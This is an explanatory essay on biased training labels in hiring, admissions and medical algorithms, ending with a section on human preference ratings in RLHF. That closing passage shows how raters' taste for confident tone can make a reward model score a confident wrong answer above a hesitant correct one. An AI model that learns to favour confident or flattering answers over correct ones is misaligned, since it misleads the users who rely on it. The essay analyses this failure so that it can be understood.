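The researchers also used language models to write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and details such as membership of a fraternity. Switching from the female to the male version raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91 on average. Proposition 2 then predicts the difference between a model's scores for the two versions:

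bias of the model = −0.64 + 0.91 × 2b

The measured bias broadly followed this line. At b = 2.5, the formula gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points, which is nearly all of the planted gap.

The model trained on the original scores had a bias of −0.64, slightly favouring the female versions. Isley and colleagues suspect that the embeddings missed something relevant to admission that correlates with gender, because models with fuller information about applicants' academic records showed almost no bias. A planted gap of 0.7 points would cancel the −0.64, much as the markdown cancelled the helpline effect.

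The researchers admitted the fifth of applicants with the highest predictions. As b increased, women's share of this group fell to almost nothing. The group's average original score also fell, because the model was replacing well-qualified women with less qualified men. The same pattern appeared with two other learning methods and a different embedding model.

### Taking gender out of the inputs

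The researchers tried redaction, replacing words such as "he" with "they". Models could still predict gender (AUC 81.3%) from clues that the two-version test can't detect.

Orthogonalization adjusts the embeddings until none of their numbers correlates with gender, which pushes selection rates towards equality. Men and women in this pool seem to have differed in ways that mattered for admission, and the group admitted by the orthogonalized models had lower original scores than the group admitted by the best method. The orthogonalized models still showed moderate bias in the two-version test.

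Marginalization, which averages the predictions for the two versions, did badly for the reason the helpline example illustrated. The embedding models gave female versions extra points, apparently for strengths that the embeddings didn't record, and averaging took those points away. Isley and colleagues found no sign that women had been getting an unfair advantage in the original scores. Among applicants with similar qualifications, men scored 0.17 points higher than women, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.41.

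The best method started with what admissions officers said they looked for, rather than taking everything in the application and trying to remove gender. The researchers turned the programme's scoring guide into 396 measures, which a language model filled in from each applicant's documents. Of these, 335 came from transcripts (grades in particular subjects, for example), 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from resumes. The researchers then trained ridge regression on these measures, still using the biased scores as labels.

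Models could predict gender from the rubric features with an AUC of only 61.7%. The rubric models showed almost no bias in the two-version test at any value of b. The groups they admitted were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores. Models using random subsets of the features, even as few as a tenth of them, showed little bias too, but they chose weaker applicants.

### Worse at the label, better at the original score

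The embedding models and the models that used both kinds of input predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric models did. The rubric models were the most accurate when measured against the original scores.

A man and a woman with the same rubric features should have about the same original score, but when b is 2, their biased scores differ by four points on average. A model that can infer gender from the text predicts this difference, which makes its predictions closer to the biased scores and further from the original ones. C in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem is close to zero here, because the rest of the text adds almost no information about the original score once the model has the rubric features.

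The set-up favoured the rubric, though, because the researchers had built it from the same scoring guide that the officers had used to produce the original scores. When the rubric model's scores differed sharply from the officers' judgments, the researchers also looked for what the rubric had missed. The rubric models chose the best group even at b = 0, when no advantage for men had been planted in the labels, so part of their lead must come from describing applicants better. The customer support firm's supervisors rate a whole year's work with a single number. If they have no guide, the firm would have to decide what a rubric should contain.

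A rubric also fails to keep out bias attached to one of its own items. Isley and colleagues tested this by raising the scores of applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowering everyone else's. The rubric models still passed the two-version test and admitted more women than the embedding models did. But as the reward for those majors grew, the rubric models admitted people with lower original scores, eventually lower than those of the people the embedding models admitted. The rubric recorded each applicant's major, so the model could learn the unjustified reward directly. The researchers had made this easier by exempting those three majors from the penalty that ridge regression puts on large weights.

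### Correcting labels by assuming how they went wrong

Some methods leave the inputs unchanged and try to correct the bias in the labels during training. They require an assumption about how the labels became biased.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study yes-or-no labels. They assume the best possible rule would select the same share of two groups and be wrong about the same share, η, of each. The labeller then randomly changes a share ν of the disadvantaged group's deserved "yes" labels to "no".

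Suppose the firm wants to predict who is a good employee, and the best rule is right 80% of the time (η = 0.2). Of the older applicants this rule would select, 80% are good. If supervisors mislabel 40% of good older employees, only 48% of those applicants are labelled "good". A model that minimises errors on the labels, and can tell who is older, will reject them all. At 35%, the figure would be 52% and the model would select them all, so a small increase in bias can reverse a yes-or-no decision for every applicant in this group.

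Blum and Stangl prove that a fairness constraint called Equal Opportunity can repair this. It requires the model to select the same share of the people labelled "good" in each group. A model that rejected every older applicant would then have to reject every good younger one as well, which would cause many errors. If r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, the most accurate model that obeys the constraint is the best possible rule whenever

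(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

With groups of equal size, the left side is 0.28 in the example, so the constraint works. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the constraint works for any ν below 1. A more general version of the theorem also allows for records missing from the training data. Other constraints do less well. Equalized Odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, fails when labels are wrong, because good older employees labelled "not good" count as false positives when the model correctly predicts that they are good.

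The theorem assumes that the labeller's errors are random among people who deserve a "yes", but real markdowns probably aren't. If supervisors take 0.4 points off older employees' ratings and the firm counts a 4 as good, an older employee who deserved a 4.1 loses the label, while one who deserved a 4.9 keeps it. The older employees still labelled "good" are then stronger than average, so the best rule would select a larger share of them than of good younger employees. That breaks the constraint, and enforcing it could make the model stricter with older applicants.

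Blum and Stangl make another strong assumption, equal base rates, which they acknowledge may not always hold. Constraining a model when its labels are sound can do harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove this for constraints on selection rates in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*. If an ordinary model would violate the constraint, forcing it to comply almost always makes its scores mean different things for different groups. If the model can't use race directly, training rewards it for inferring race from the candidate's file. It may then penalise strong minority candidates whose files resemble those of majority candidates.

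Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, instead assume that a biased labeller tries to be accurate, so the labels stay as close to the truth as the bias allows. They also assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, such as equal rates of "yes" in each group. Under the equal-rates criterion, the bias multiplies the odds of a "yes" by the same factor for everyone in a group. If it halves the odds, a person with a 50% chance of deserving a "yes" gets one 33% of the time, and a person with a 90% chance gets one 82% of the time.

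The correction gives each record a weight and leaves the labels unchanged. The software trains a model, checks which group the model selects too rarely, gives more weight to that group's "yes" records and less to its "no" records, and trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of people.

They tested it by planting errors in a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing the labels of a random fifth of the training images to "2". A model trained on these labels classified 88.18% of the test images correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.16%, close to the 97.85% from a model trained on correct labels. The planted errors didn't fit the method's assumption, because multiplying the odds can't turn an unmistakable 7 into a 2. The method therefore seems to tolerate some departure from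 that assumption. But the researchers had specified that 2s should make up 10% of the images. To use the method, the firm would need to know how many of its older employees are really good, which it can't learn from its ratings.

The assumption that labellers are honest is also doubtful for supervisors. Some of the retail managers Benson and colleagues studied may have inflated the scores of people they feared losing. If only one branch's supervisors are prejudiced against older employees, a single correction factor for all older employees will overcorrect the ratings from every other branch.

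A third approach changes the loss, the penalty that a model receives for each error during training. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) describes a surrogate loss, which on average gives the same penalty with noisy labels as the ordinary loss would give with correct ones. Suppose supervisors label 20% of good older employees "not good" and make no other mistakes. For an older employee labelled "good", the surrogate is

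1.25 × (loss if the label is "good") − 0.25 × (loss if the label is "not good")

The extra weight makes up for the good employees who lost their label. The fairness constraints need a similar correction, since they too rely on the noisy labels.

The correction requires an error rate for each group. If half of the firm's older employees were good and supervisors had made no mistakes, but the firm assumed a 20% error rate, the correction would train the model as though 62.5% were good. To estimate the rate properly, the firm would need a second measure of performance for at least some of its staff.

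### Buying more of the same labels

Collecting more records, a common response to a biased model, widened the true gap between men and women in Li and colleagues' income simulation. They found similar patterns with all five ways they tried of choosing which records to label next, from random choice to methods designed for fairness.

Some of these methods collect more labels for the group that the model serves worse, but biased labels can lead them to choose the wrong group. The model identified a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men when judged by the income labels, so such a method would treat men as disadvantaged, even though women were worse off from the start when judged by the simulated quality. The two rates looked equal on the income labels after about 80 new records, and a developer might reasonably have stopped there and reported success while the gap measured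 against the simulated quality was still growing.

On the tweets Li and colleagues used, the gap between the model's accuracy for African American English and for other tweets appeared to narrow as the model learned from more of the biased labels. But the gap widened when accuracy was measured against more careful labels. An employer who paid for another round of ratings from the same supervisors would be taking a similar risk.

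### Changing the gap in real hiring decisions

Zhang and colleagues also changed the gap between groups in real hiring data. A service-industry employer had screened 2,501 applicants, passing 60% of white applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants, so the impact ratios were about .77 for Black applicants and .62 for Hispanic applicants. The researchers raised the ratios by adding copies of Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed, or synthetic records resembling them, and lowered the ratios by removing some of these applicants. They didn't change anyone's label.

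They trained 9,702 models on a personality-style questionnaire, interview transcripts or both. The table gives the average impact ratio for non-white applicants when the models passed the top half of the applicants in the test data:

| Impact ratio in the training labels | Questionnaire | Interview | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | .724 | .835 | .768 |
| 0.8 | .743 | .845 | .781 |
| 1.0 | .768 | .853 | .799 |
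| 1.2 | .807 | .867 | .818 |
| 1.4 | .854 | .891 | .850 |

The researchers describe the relation as linear, although the later steps are larger than the earlier ones. It is also weak, because raising the ratio in the training labels by 0.1 raised the models' ratio by about 0.01 with both kinds of input. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account of the same experiment, reports correlations between .11 and .45 for different groups and inputs.

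Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, reasonably cite the linear relation as a reason to worry that large gaps in training labels will entrench inequality. But the small slope also means that closing the gap in the labels does little to narrow it in the predictions. When the researchers equalised the pass rates in the training data, the impact ratio for the most accurate type of model rose from .715 to .747 for Black applicants and from .611 to .649 for Hispanic applicants, both still below 0.8. The model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%.

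In the admissions experiment, by contrast, nearly all of the planted gap reached the predictions. One likely reason is that the admissions embeddings predicted gender almost perfectly, while answers to a questionnaire or five interview questions may be weaker clues to race. If so, adding successful Black and Hispanic applicants to the data will also raise the scores of white applicants who gave similar answers. Applicants' answers may also have differed between groups in ways that predicted the employer's decisions, and changing the pass rates doesn't remove those differences.

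Accuracy here means agreement with the employer's original decisions. The researchers had no data on how anyone later performed, so they could not tell whether the models that agreed less were selecting worse applicants or correcting the employer's mistakes.

### When the reference is biased too

The admissions scores raise the same problem. If the officers already undervalued women by half a point, a model that removed all of the planted bias would still reproduce that error. A model that also corrected the officers' error would seem to choose weaker applicants when judged by their original scores. The comparison after adjusting for rubric features found no significant gender gap, but some of those features are judgments, such as how strongly a recommender endorsed the applicant. If recommenders undervalue women, adjusting for their endorsements hides that bias.

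Isley and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment using first-year grades in core quantitative courses, which are less open to bias than officers' scores. They raised men's grades and lowered women's, trained models on the altered grades, and looked at the real grades of the students each model ranked highest. The rubric models again chose better students than the embedding models, and the planted bias changed the gender balance of their choices much less. This is better evidence for the method, although it covers only one part of the degree and only students who were admitted and enrolled.

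Even with a perfect reference, a planted bias is much simpler than the bias in supervisors' ratings. In the main admissions experiment, the planted bias had the same average size for every woman, whatever her application contained. Supervisors may mark down only people who ask for flexible hours, or only people at one branch. A method that removes the planted bias could leave much of the supervisors' bias in place.

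## Deployed systems trained on judgments and proxies

Employers and hospitals train systems on labels whose bias nobody chose, so its size and pattern are unknown. Upturn (2018) listed Target, Hilton, Cisco, PepsiCo, Amazon and Ikea among the employers testing or adopting predictive hiring tools. How much researchers can learn about a deployed system depends mostly on whether they have evidence about the target construct other than the label, which they sometimes have in medicine but rarely in hiring.

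### Fifty employees as a label

The vendor pymetrics screened job applicants with online games intended to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a client, it had some of the client's current employees play the same games. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe these employees as 50 to 100 high performers, identified from the client's performance data. The software then learned to distinguish their play from that of other players in pymetrics's database.

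The label here records whether a player is one of the chosen employees. Supervisors' ratings can affect it, because they are often the only performance data a client has. Past hiring affects it too. The software compares the chosen employees with players in general, not with the client's weaker employees, so it can reward anything that distinguishes the client's staff from other people, whether or not it helps them do the job.

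Suppose the customer support firm used this method. Its supervisors rate everyone accurately, and older and younger employees perform equally well, but 80% of the staff are under 50 because of whom the firm used to hire. Its 50 best employees will include about 40 younger ones. If half of the comparison players are under 50, and the two sets count equally in training, the chance that a player is one of the chosen employees, given only their age group, is

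younger: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62%

older: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 29%

By default, pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 50%. A model that had learned only to distinguish applicants by age would recommend every younger applicant and no older ones, even though every rating was accurate. A model trained on all the firm's staff, with their ratings as labels, would have found no difference between the age groups.

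In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) traced bias in AI to the human behaviour it imitates or to a biased data set. To address this, the company tested each model, typically on more than 10,000 players who had given their gender and race. If the impact ratio fell below 0.8, its data scientists looked for another combination of game features. If they found none, they didn't release the model.

Wilson and colleagues checked the code in 2020 and confirmed that it tested models in this way. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the test by feeding in distorted employee data. The company paid for the audit and several of its staff co-wrote the paper, though the contract let the auditors publish unfavourable results. The auditors agreed in advance not to examine whether the traits in the games are related to job performance. The test covered gender and race but not age, so it wouldn't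 have caught the problem in the example.

### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined these models' recommendations using records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Among applicants who gave their race, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio is about 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

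As with the hiring audits, an average over all jobs can hide gaps in individual ones. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs, and each job has its own model. The first model recommends 40 Black and 60 white applicants, an impact ratio of .67. The second recommends 60 Black and 50 white applicants. Together, the models recommend 100 Black and 110 white applicants, a ratio of .91.

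Bommasani and colleagues therefore analysed each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test, 82 (10.62%) had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Without the correction for false positives from running hundreds of tests, the figure would be 17.6%. The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions had an adverse impact. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

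The results don't show that the employers' labels were at fault, because Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. At the 82 positions, the software may have copied a bias in the client's choice of employees or the make-up of its existing staff. It may also have picked up real differences in skills the job required.

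Testing before release makes the cause harder to find. If every model had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on the test players, a lower ratio among real applicants suggests that those applicants differed from the test players, which could happen even with perfect labels. Acceptable ratios at the other 690 positions don't show that the labels were sound either, because pymetrics had selected its models for their ratios. Selecting models this way can remove a biased label's effect on group averages while leaving the model wrong about individuals.

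A fault in one client's label could also affect applicants to other companies. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that screened applicants for more than one company, so some people may have been compared with the staff of a company they hadn't applied to. Different models also tended to reject the same people. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

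### Scoring recorded interviews

Other vendors train software to imitate people who score interviews. The best known is HireVue. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 used its algorithms as of May 2023, according to Bommasani and colleagues. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, describes how the company built its scoring models. HireVue hired 30 evaluators and trained them to rate recorded answers from real applicants on 15 competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving. At least two evaluators rated each answer, and the software learned to predict their average rating from a transcript.

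The software's scores correlated .66 on average with the evaluators' ratings. Those ratings had a reliability of .66, which limits that correlation to about .81 (the square root of .66), so the software captured much of what the evaluators agreed on. Across five employers and 1,124 people, its scores correlated .24 with current or later job performance. Liff and colleagues compare this with .32 for structured interviews scored by people, but that figure comes from earlier research, and they had no human scores for the same 1,124 people.

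Differences between groups were small, with no group scoring more than 0.14 standard deviations below its comparison group on any competency in the main sample. HireVue had trained the software with a penalty for group differences, and the evaluators' ratings differed little between groups. However, Liff and colleagues didn't have applicants' self-reported gender, race and age for that sample, so they used software to guess these from video images. Those guesses were right about race 87% of the time, and putting people in the wrong group makes a measured gap smaller than the real one.

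Amazon researchers tried a similar approach with recent hires at a large technology company. Liu, McNeney and colleagues, in *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, had 3,174 people record spoken answers to five workplace scenarios. Psychologists listened to the answers and scored seven skills. The software learned to predict their average scores from transcripts, and managers separately rated how well the same people did their jobs. The correlations were:

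| Comparison | Range across the seven skills |
|---|---|
| Software and psychologists | .66 to .74 |
| Psychologists and managers' overall ratings | .07 to .16 |
| Software and managers' overall ratings | .08 to .17 |

The software predicted managers' ratings about as well as the psychologists did, so imitating the psychologists lost almost no predictive accuracy. However, the psychologists' scores were only weakly related to the managers' ratings. A developer who looked only at the first row would think the model was excellent.

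The correlations are low partly because the company had already selected these people with tests and interviews. Liu and colleagues corrected for this and for random error in the managers' ratings, which raised the software's correlations to between .19 and .25. The scores also covered interpersonal skills and decision making, which are only part of a software engineer's job.

The psychologists' scores look less reliable than the published figures suggest. One psychologist's scores had a reliability of .21 to .29, and Liu and colleagues report .91 to .94 for the average across psychologists. But five or six psychologists scored each person they used, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives .57 to .71 for an average of that many scores. The published .91 to .94 matches the formula's result for 40 raters, the size of the whole pool.

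### An accent that the software never hears

Liu and colleagues gave the software transcripts rather than audio so that it couldn't respond directly to accent or pitch. But the psychologists who produced the labels had heard the recordings. If, despite their training in avoiding bias, they gave lower ratings to people with certain accents, the labels would include that bias, and the software could reproduce it from any wording typical of those people.

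The results are compatible with this. Asian participants averaged 0.43 standard deviations below white participants in the psychologists' scores and 0.50 below in the software's. Most of the gap came from Asian participants who had lived mainly outside English-speaking countries, who averaged 0.56 below white participants in the psychologists' scores and 0.68 below in the software's. For Asian participants from English-speaking countries, the gap was 0.20 standard deviations in both sets of scores.

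The overall gap between Asian and white participants shrank from 0.20 to 0.18 points. It grew in standard deviations because the software's scores were less spread out than the psychologists', as in the worked example about age. An employer that picks the top scorers would therefore select the two groups at slightly more unequal rates with the software's scores than with the psychologists'.

None of this proves that the psychologists were biased. Some participants may have expressed themselves less clearly in English, which matters in a job that involves explaining things to colleagues. The transcription software also got more words wrong in Chinese-accented (21%) and Indian-accented (18%) speech than in American-accented speech (11%), which could have lowered some scores without any prejudice.

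### When managers' ratings are the test of bias

Liu and colleagues report that the software's scores showed "no predictive bias". To test this, they checked whether people with the same score got the same average job rating regardless of group. If members of one group consistently got better ratings than their scores predicted, the scores would be too low for that group.

The test works only if the managers' ratings are fair. Suppose the customer support firm scores interviews with software that marks older people down by 0.4 points. Older and younger employees are equally good, and apart from any markdown, both the score and the supervisor's rating equal a person's true performance. The result then depends on what the supervisors do:

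| Supervisors' markdown of older employees | Older employees' ratings, compared with younger ones who have the same score | What the test indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 higher | Scores underrate older people |
| 0.4 | The same | No predictive bias |
| 0.6 | 0.2 lower | Scores overrate older people |

The scores are equally unfair in all three rows. In the second, supervisors share the software's bias, so the test detects no bias. In the third, supervisors are even harsher on older workers than the software is, and the firm might conclude that it should lower older applicants' scores further. Psychologists who score interviews and managers who rate employees may well share prejudices, since they often work in the same country and culture.

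Liu and colleagues' test was also too small to reliably detect a small bias. They calculated that it had a 41% chance of doing so in the comparison involving Asian employees and a 14% chance in the one involving Black employees. Even if every manager had been perfectly fair, the test would most likely have missed a small bias against Black employees.

Liff and colleagues had one criterion that didn't come from supervisors. At a healthcare company's call centre, they compared scores with customers' answers to a satisfaction survey. Customers can be prejudiced too, as the home-services platform suggested, but they don't know what a supervisor thinks of the employee. Agreement between two such different sources is therefore better evidence than agreement between two people in the same office. But Liff and colleagues had no demographic data for that sample, so they couldn't use it to check for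 bias.

### The professional case for these tools

Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, argues that such systems already meet the standards for selection tests. The two most important are that a test relates to the job and gives reliable scores. Campion reviews nearly 20 studies, including the work at HireVue and Amazon, and concludes that software scores applications and interviews about as well as trained people do, predicts job performance at least as well as existing methods, and doesn't widen gaps in pass rates between groups.

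Software has advantages besides accuracy. It applies the same rule to every file, and an employer can control what information it receives and examine what it gives weight to, which isn't possible with a recruiter. The realistic alternative is usually human judgment, which costs more and may contain the same prejudices, so refusing to automate does not free an employer from its interviewers' bias.

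Campion accepts that a model will reflect any bias in its training data, and calls for research on whether group differences in past data come from real differences in skill or from bias. Campion would presume that the data are sound, on the principle of innocent until proven guilty. If ratings are the only evidence, no number of further ratings could overturn this presumption.

A model trained on sound labels can still be biased, so Campion's further claim that a model can't contain bias if its training data don't is true only in a narrow sense. In Isley and colleagues' analysis, such a model can score the male and female versions of a file differently because the file leaves out information. In the pymetrics example, a model trained on accurate ratings rejected every older applicant.

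Most of the studies of group gaps compare the software with the people it imitates, so "no increase" means no increase over gaps that may already contain bias. These tools seem to meet the profession's standards, but those standards let employers use supervisors' ratings to show that a test relates to the job. Meeting them therefore doesn't establish that the ratings are fair.

### Amazon's résumé tool

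Much of the public distrust that Campion describes goes back to a recruiting tool at Amazon. The tool became public through a Reuters report, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), although Campion calls it a court case. According to Dastin, a team began building the tool in 2014. It gave applicants one to five stars and was trained on résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

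Amazon changed the software to ignore these terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't use others, and later disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The usual explanation for why the software marked down the word "women's" is that its training labels were biased. If recruiters had preferred men to equally good women, applicants whose résumés mentioned women's clubs would have had less success, and the software would have learned to penalize the word. The penalty fits this explanation well because "women's" is an unusually clear clue to gender.

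Isley and colleagues suggest that missing inputs could also have produced the penalty. If the men who applied had done more programming in their spare time and the résumés didn't show it, the word "women's" would have helped predict a real difference, even if the recruiters had been fair.

A shortage of women in the data need not by itself produce a penalty, though news coverage often blames it. If 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires a tenth of each, the word "women's" doesn't help predict who gets hired. The shortage matters if developers train the software to recognise résumés that resemble those of existing staff, as pymetrics did with game play. The software would then mark down résumés containing "women's" because few employees had the word on theirs.

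These explanations call for different remedies. Better inputs would shrink a penalty caused by missing information, but not one caused by recruiters' prejudice. A different comparison group would help if the problem was resemblance to existing staff. Amazon hasn't published the data outsiders would need to identify the cause, and there may have been more than one.

### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

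Hospitals record much more about their patients than employers do about their staff, including test results that don't depend on one person's opinion. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used such records to study a commercial system that chose patients for a care programme offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Hospitals and insurers were applying systems of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

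The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs. The label was a patient's total medical costs over a year, which the software predicted from the previous year's insurance records, without using race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the system was roughly calibrated to its label for both groups.

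But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of about 26%. Black patients also had worse results on tests for blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. The tests matter because people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so the count of conditions may well understate how ill the Black patients were.

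The two findings are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, costs were about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to appointments, and that doctors may treat Black patients differently or Black patients may trust doctors less. The cost records were accurate, but they measured spending rather than need, and the gap between the two differed by race.

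Leaving race out of the inputs didn't help. The software used past spending as an input, so it treated a Black patient and a white patient with the same past spending as alike, even though the Black patient was probably sicker.

To measure the gap's effect, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They compared white patients just above the cutoff with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

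### Retraining on another label

The researchers then trained new models on the same patients and inputs with three different labels: total cost, avoidable cost (such as emergency visits) and the number of active chronic conditions. With total cost as the label, 14.1% of the patients above the 97th percentile were Black. With chronic conditions as the label, 26.7% were.

The 26.7% is well short of the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation used the illnesses patients actually had in the year being predicted, whereas a model has to forecast them. It also swapped patients only across racial lines. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the label, while the 46.5% is a better guide to how much need the original system was missing.

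Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut this excess by 84%.

The hospital had a measure of need for the same patients, so the researchers could tell which way the label was wrong, by roughly how much, and what a different label would change. Few audits of hiring systems have established as much. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that even a hospital that keeps cost as its label may do better with fewer inputs.

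### Patients' pain instead of doctors' grades

Cost is a record of spending, not a judgment of quality. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) is a closer parallel to supervisors' ratings because it replaced an expert's rating. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from an X-ray, usually on a scale from 0 to 4 that dates from the 1950s. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Some doctors concluded that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

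Most software for reading knee X-rays is trained to predict the radiologist's grade, so it also learns to miss whatever radiologists miss. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how much pain patients reported, using X-rays and questionnaires from a US study of 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it.

The researchers then measured how much the racial gap in pain shrank when they compared patients with equally severe arthritis. It shrank by 9% when they used radiologists' grades to measure severity and by 43% when they used the software's predictions. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The software also predicted pain better overall.

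The software used only the X-ray, so Pierson and colleagues argue that much of the unexplained pain comes from something in the knee that the standard grade doesn't measure. This matters because surgeons use the grade to help decide who gets a knee replacement. The software did better when trained on data from a diverse group of patients, which suggests that the signs left out of the grade are less common, or less painful, among white patients.

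Later research has weakened that argument. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that software can identify a patient's race from chest X-rays and several other kinds of scan, even where radiologists can't. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used knee X-rays from the same US study to train models that predicted better than chance whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Knee anatomy doesn't determine what people eat or drink, so the models must have used indirect clues, such as which clinic took the X-ray.

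A model trained to predict pain from X-rays could use clues to a patient's race too. If Black patients' extra pain came entirely from stress, a model that could detect race would still predict more pain for them, and its predictions would seem to explain the gap. The effect of stress would then be a bias in the label, and the model would reproduce it.

Comparisons within one racial group are safer. If the software predicts which Black patients have more pain than other Black patients, it can't be relying on race to tell them apart, though it could still be relying on their clinic or income. A stronger test would check whether patients with high predicted pain but low grades from radiologists get more relief from knee surgery than other patients with low grades.

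Pain reports are still useful. Patients know things about their pain that no radiologist can see, and their reports aren't limited to what a scale from the 1950s captures. But they measure something different and have different faults. The same would be true of customers' ratings if an employer used them to replace supervisors' ratings.

### Reviews drafted with AI

Language models may soon become a new source of shared error in supervisors' ratings. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that JPMorgan Chase was letting employees use its in-house language model to help write year-end performance reviews. Any manager can get similar help by pasting a few notes into a general-purpose chatbot. Firms that train models on reviews from these years will be using some text that other models wrote.

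The effect of software-drafted reviews depends on when the manager chooses the score. If the manager chooses it before the software writes the comments, the score is no worse than it would be without the software. Training on those comments would still be a problem, because they may reflect the software's usual phrasing more than the employee's work. If the manager reads the draft first and picks a score to match, the software has influenced the rating itself.

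Shared software can also make ratings look more reliable, as a shared prejudice does. Suppose the firm's ratings have a variance of 1, of which two supervisors share 0.60, for a reliability of .60. Both supervisors now paste the same project notes into the same software, and its slant adds a shared error with a variance of 0.20 to their scores. Then

reliability = (0.60 + 0.20) / (1 + 0.20) = .67

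The supervisors agree more than they used to, but the proportion of variance that reflects their own shared opinion has fallen from 60% to 50%.

Drafting software might also improve some reviews, for instance by reminding a manager of work from January that the manager had forgotten by December. Which effect is larger is an open question. A firm can investigate it only if it records which reviews began as machine drafts and keeps the notes the manager typed in.

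## Human ratings of AI answers as training labels

Developers also train language models on ratings, in which people judge a model's answers instead of an employee's work. These ratings can also suffer from contamination and deficiency. The damage can be greater because training changes the model's answers to make them score better.

### From choices to rewards

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see a question with two answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The language model then writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

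Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard formula linking scores to choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards. If they are 2 and 1, the model predicts that raters will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the rewards.

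The label is the rater's choice, and the target construct is the quality of the answer, which for most purposes includes correctness. Length, a confident tone or agreement with the user can contaminate the label, and the label is deficient if raters can't check the facts.

Suppose the customer support firm builds a chatbot and asks its supervisors to compare pairs of answers. When two answers are equally good, the supervisors choose a confident one over a hesitant one 60% of the time, so the reward model learns to add 0.41 points for a confident tone. Few supervisors know the rule for an obscure kind of refund, so when two answers about it have the same tone, they choose the correct one over a wrong one only 55% of the time. The reward model therefore learns to add only 0.20 points for correctness on these questions.

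| Answer about the refund | For correctness | For tone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but hesitant | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Wrong but confident | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The wrong answer gets the higher reward, although the supervisors lean towards correct answers whenever the tone is equal.

### What raters reward besides correctness

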